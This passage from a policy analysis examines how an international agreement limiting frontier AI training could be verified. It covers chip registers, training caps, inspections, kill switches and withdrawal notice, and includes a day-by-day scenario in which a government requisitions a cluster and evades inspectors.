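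Chips sold before the agreement are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but found the buildings for only 15% of the 20.2 million. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies would do better. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could hide clusters on the seabed, though it is unclear whether anyone could build one there large enough to train a frontier model.

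Hidden chips are a smaller problem for company reserves than for secret state programmes, because a company with customers and building permits cannot easily conceal 100,000 chips. The more serious problem is that a government can take over a data centre without moving anything, so the register would still list the chips correctly but not show the takeover. The register should therefore name each cluster's main tenants as well as its owner, and states should report a change of control when it happens instead of waiting for the next update.

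### Caps on training and on clusters

A cap on training runs limits the activity itself, so inspectors need to be able to recognise training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power use and network traffic. The operators of those data centres cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises training.

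A cap on the chips that companies own would shrink the reserve directly. If a state's companies could own no more than the equivalent of 20,000 H100s in total, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about two years, instead of 145 days on 100,000 chips. The cap would have to be national, because companies could get around a limit on each site by splitting their clusters. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections, although these had at most 10 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. Cloud companies would oppose a national cap more strongly than almost any other term, since it would limit their whole business.

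As a compromise, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could let chips communicate quickly within groups of, for example, 128, but restrict the connections between groups. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when answering users' questions, so the company could keep selling AI services. A government that seized the cluster would have to rewire it before a large training run, and cameras would show the rewiring.

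Scher and Thiergart think the limit would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code. Ansari is less confident, because training methods that need less communication are improving quickly. Even if the limit worked, it would delay the government only for as long as it took to obtain and install networking equipment, so the agreement should restrict stocks of that equipment too.

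### Inspecting companies without exposing their secrets

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could begin these with little preparation, but the results would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. The other three are security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power consumption. Baker and colleagues think states could get round these three until engineers make substantial progress.

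Progress on secure on-chip tracking has been slow. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it was at least two years away. A year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and expected the necessary chip security to take another two to five years. In April 2026 Ansari cited estimates of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend on inspectors inside the buildings.

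Companies would object to inspections because inspectors might steal or leak their methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which covers export controls, rates on-site inspection as established but invasive. It rates remote video inspection as relatively invasive only during setup, and customer identity checks as not invasive. The draft treaty would let inspectors examine code and data on site, but it would require their access to be logged and forbid them to remove any storage device.

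Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job to confirm that the company had described it accurately, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak. Belfield describes a lighter check, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor finds out whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

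Protecting trade secrets also helps the agreement, because an inspector who took a training method home would shorten their own country's breakout time.

Inspections of known clusters can also miss research done elsewhere. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a violator who develops forbidden methods on small secret clusters and uses a large monitored one only for the final training run. A government could do this with a small state laboratory and a company's data centre. It would do much of the experimental work first, then need the company for a few months of training. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the training code, but only while the government let them see it.

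### Reporting a change of control

A separate clause could require a state to report any measure that gives it control of a registered cluster or its main user, including emergency decrees, requisitions, production orders, share purchases and military contracts. The clause would not prevent takeovers, but a secret one would be a breach even if partners could not prove that the government meant to train a forbidden model. Such a clause would have barred the Dutch government from keeping its order at Nexperia secret for 12 days, and Canada from quietly buying Eldorado's shares.

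It is hard to decide which contracts to report. Governments buy computing so often that reporting every purchase would make the few important ones hard to find. But a high threshold would miss too much, since 10,000 H100s running at 40% of capacity would reach the draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. One solution is to report the site, dates and amount of computing for each large contract but keep its purpose confidential. Ordinary use of existing models could be exempt if the usual monitoring stayed in place. Defence ministries would still object, because even this list would help an enemy choose targets.

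Informal control would escape the clause altogether, because a minister's telephone call to a chief executive has no date or signature to report.

### Laws against requisition

A law barring ministers from requisitioning companies for frontier training would help mainly because repealing it would take time and give public warning. The agreement could add to the delay and the warning by requiring the government to notify its partners when it introduces a repeal bill, and to wait 90 days before the repeal takes effect. If the legislature ignored the waiting period, the breach would at least be public.

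The draft treaty requires the government to disable its companies' clusters on withdrawal, so the law would have to leave it enough power to do that. The law should therefore allow the government to seize chips to disable them but forbid it from seizing them for frontier training.

A law against requisition also wouldn't stop a company from helping the state willingly. To prevent that, the state would need to make training above the cap a crime for company directors and staff, even when a minister ordered the work. Engineers could then cite the law when they refused. Companies would probably welcome protection for their property but not personal liability for their directors. Governments would resist the arrangement, since few want to promise not to use an emergency power.

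### Weights and keys in foreign hands

Putting model weights out of a government's reach would block its fastest route to a frontier model. If an agreement withdrew the most capable existing models from use, companies could encrypt their weights and split each key between two states, so that neither could decrypt them alone. This would need no new chips. However, a breach would be almost impossible to detect, because nobody can prove that a company kept no extra copy. The method also would not work for models in commercial use, because the company needs working copies to serve its customers.

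Control over chips would be more powerful. Scher and colleagues mention three ways to deter withdrawal: switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several states renew their licences, and clusters located in third countries, which could confiscate them. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some kind of kill switch.

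None of the chip-based controls is ready. Ansari says hardware off-switches need research and development. He calls a system in which several governments must approve each training run "speculative", since it has no prototype and nobody has settled what happens when one government fails to reply. He thinks the main objection to disabling hardware remotely is political. If a state's hospitals and banks relied on AI, accepting an off-switch would give its rivals a way to hurt it in an unrelated dispute. Requiring several states to agree before anyone disabled a cluster would reduce this danger but slow the response to a real violation.

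Hosting clusters in a third country requires no new technology, but it gives the host country part of the reserve. Moving a cluster from France to the UAE would make it harder for France to seize and easier for the UAE.

### Tracking researchers

The draft treaty suggests interviewing researchers who have worked on restricted topics and monitoring where they are employed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds are critical to frontier development. If 200 of them left their companies within a month for an employer they would not name, partners would have good reason to ask why. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, is a partial precedent.

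Employment monitoring would seriously harm civil liberties, because officials would track people for what they know, even if they had done nothing wrong. A repressive government could use the records to stop researchers from emigrating, and a government planning to break the agreement could use them as a call-up list. Seven of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include a chip registry, but only two include employment monitoring, and Aaron Scher co-wrote both.

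A milder version would have companies report how many research staff had left for government bodies or military contractors, without naming anyone. Staff tracking of either kind would miss a production order or a contract, because the staff would not change employers. The draft treaty's protections for whistleblowers would help more. They would void any confidentiality agreement that stopped someone from reporting a violation, and states would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

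### Notice before leaving

Finke proposes that a state be allowed to withdraw only in extraordinary circumstances and with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has been far behind but now has enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is just starting to build a data centre. He wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it, so he bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, not on the 12 months planned for a gigawatt-scale site.

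Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010. Finke assumes that members cannot prevent or predict an outsider's compute purchases, and that construction does not get faster. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

His notice period is therefore meant to protect a state that needs to leave, and it may not suit the partners who stay. They need to know what the departing state could do before the notice ends. Training would still be forbidden, but the government might be free to take over a company, hire staff and prepare the machines. The table applies a 120-day notice to the illustrative breakout times for three kinds of company, assuming the agreement forbids using the near-frontier model.

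| What the state starts with | Breakout time without notice | Preparation it could do during the notice | Time from notice to model | Delay from the notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company with near-frontier weights | 17 days | All 17 days | 120 days | 103 days |
| A company that adapts open models | 100 days | All 40 days | 180 days | 80 days |
| A bare data centre with 100,000 chips | 335 days | 120 of 190 days | 335 days | None |

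Giving notice would delay a state with near-frontier weights the most, so that state would have the most to gain by giving none. A state that needed nearly a year to prepare would lose no time, because it would spend the whole notice period preparing, and its partners would still get 335 days' warning. If the agreement also banned preparation during the notice period, giving notice would delay every state by 120 days.

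A fixed notice period also becomes less adequate as chips accumulate. In Gan's illustrative model, two countries will keep to a pause voluntarily only while the follower would need at least 6.89 months of secret work to catch up. As compute grows, the catch-up time falls below that threshold after 18.9 months. Negotiators could recalculate the notice period each year from the register, or cap compute growth so that the original period stayed long enough.

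### A decree, day by day

Suppose an agreement requires states to report a change of control within 24 hours and otherwise follows the deadlines in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A renouncing state's national AI company has 200,000 H100s and willing staff. The government needs three days to secure the sites, a week to reorganise and 72 days to train a model the size of Grok 4. Inspectors already work at the data centre.

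| Day | The government | Its partners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Signs a decree requisitioning the cluster, declares the site sensitive and sends the inspectors out | Do not know yet |
| 1 | Files its report, citing cyber defence | Ask for an explanation |
| 3 | Has acknowledged the question within the 36 hours allowed; controls the site | Wait |
| 6 | Replies on the last permitted day that the work is classified | Request a challenge inspection |
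| 8 | Objects | Approve the inspection, if the treaty's council can agree in two days |
| 9 | Must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision | Count the chips and find no forbidden training |
| 10 | Starts training | Still have inspectors on site |
| 11 | Expels the inspectors | Declare a violation, stop chip exports and prepare sanctions |
| 82 | Has the model | |

The government meets every deadline until day 10, and the inspection on day 9 finds nothing because training has not begun. The draft treaty makes the first step easier because it allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites. A better clause would forbid any reduction in monitoring after a change of control. Sending the inspectors out on day 0 would then be a violation, and partners could respond ten days before training started. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define refusal to cooperate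 as a violation even when nobody has seen forbidden activity.

The vote on day 8 might also fail. Under the draft, the executive council must approve a challenge inspection by consensus. Its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Each would keep its own intelligence effort, but that would not get inspectors into a facility.

After day 11, the partners have 71 days to respond. A halt to chip exports would hardly affect a run that short. Sanctions might change the government's mind, and the draft allows sabotage or military force as a last resort. Partners could also restart their own programmes. A partner with a similar cluster and willing companies that began reorganising on day 11 would have its model on day 90, about a week behind the violating state. That partner's companies would then help deter violations, which conflicts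 with the agreement's aim of reducing such reserves.

Secrecy would remove most of this warning. If the government signed an unpublished decree the day after updating its register and kept inspectors away by claiming a security fault, it could have the model a week before the next update was due. Displaced customers might raise the alarm, but the government could prepare excuses to give them. If the model's weights were near-frontier, the government would need no training and could be using the model by day 10.

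A state could evade the reporting clause even more easily through informal control. The company's directors could agree with a minister to start a "research expansion" on the company's own machines, with no decree or government contract to report. This would probably come to light only if inspectors were monitoring the chips or an employee disclosed it.

### Terms that depend on each other

| Term | Can it work with today's technology? | What it needs beside it | Who would resist most |
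| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Register | Yes, for large clusters | Physical counts; reports of new control | States with military clusters |
| Cap on training | Yes, with inspectors on site | Monitoring that continues after a takeover | Developers |
| Cap on companies' chips | Yes | Tracking of new chips | Cloud companies and their hosts |
| Limits on connections | Probably soon | Cameras; limits on spare equipment | Cloud companies |
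| Reports of state control | Yes | Whistleblowers | Defence ministries |
| Bar on requisition | Yes | A training ban that binds companies too | Governments |
| Shared keys to chips | No | New hardware; rules for joint decisions | Governments |
| Staff reporting | Yes | Strong privacy limits | Researchers |
| Withdrawal notice | Yes | A ban on preparation | Governments that fear outsiders |

The most practical combination of terms starts with the cap on training and inspectors who stay at the largest clusters regardless of who controls them. These would catch a company that helps the state willingly as well as one that is commandeered. Inspectors can use the register to see where to go, and reports of state control give an earlier warning when a government acts formally. Limits on connections or on the growth of private compute would then give partners more time to act on the warning.

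Adding all the other terms could make the agreement less stable. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation worthwhile until month 31.8 instead of month 18.9, while doubling it makes cooperation not worthwhile from the start. That favours close inspection of a few dozen large sites over tracking thousands of researchers. Host states would still have to admit foreign inspectors to buildings that their own armed forces might use, and would probably demand the same access in return. Companies might accept inspectors more readily if membership secured their chip supply, as Belfield proposes, but they would have much less reason to accept a cap on chip purchases.
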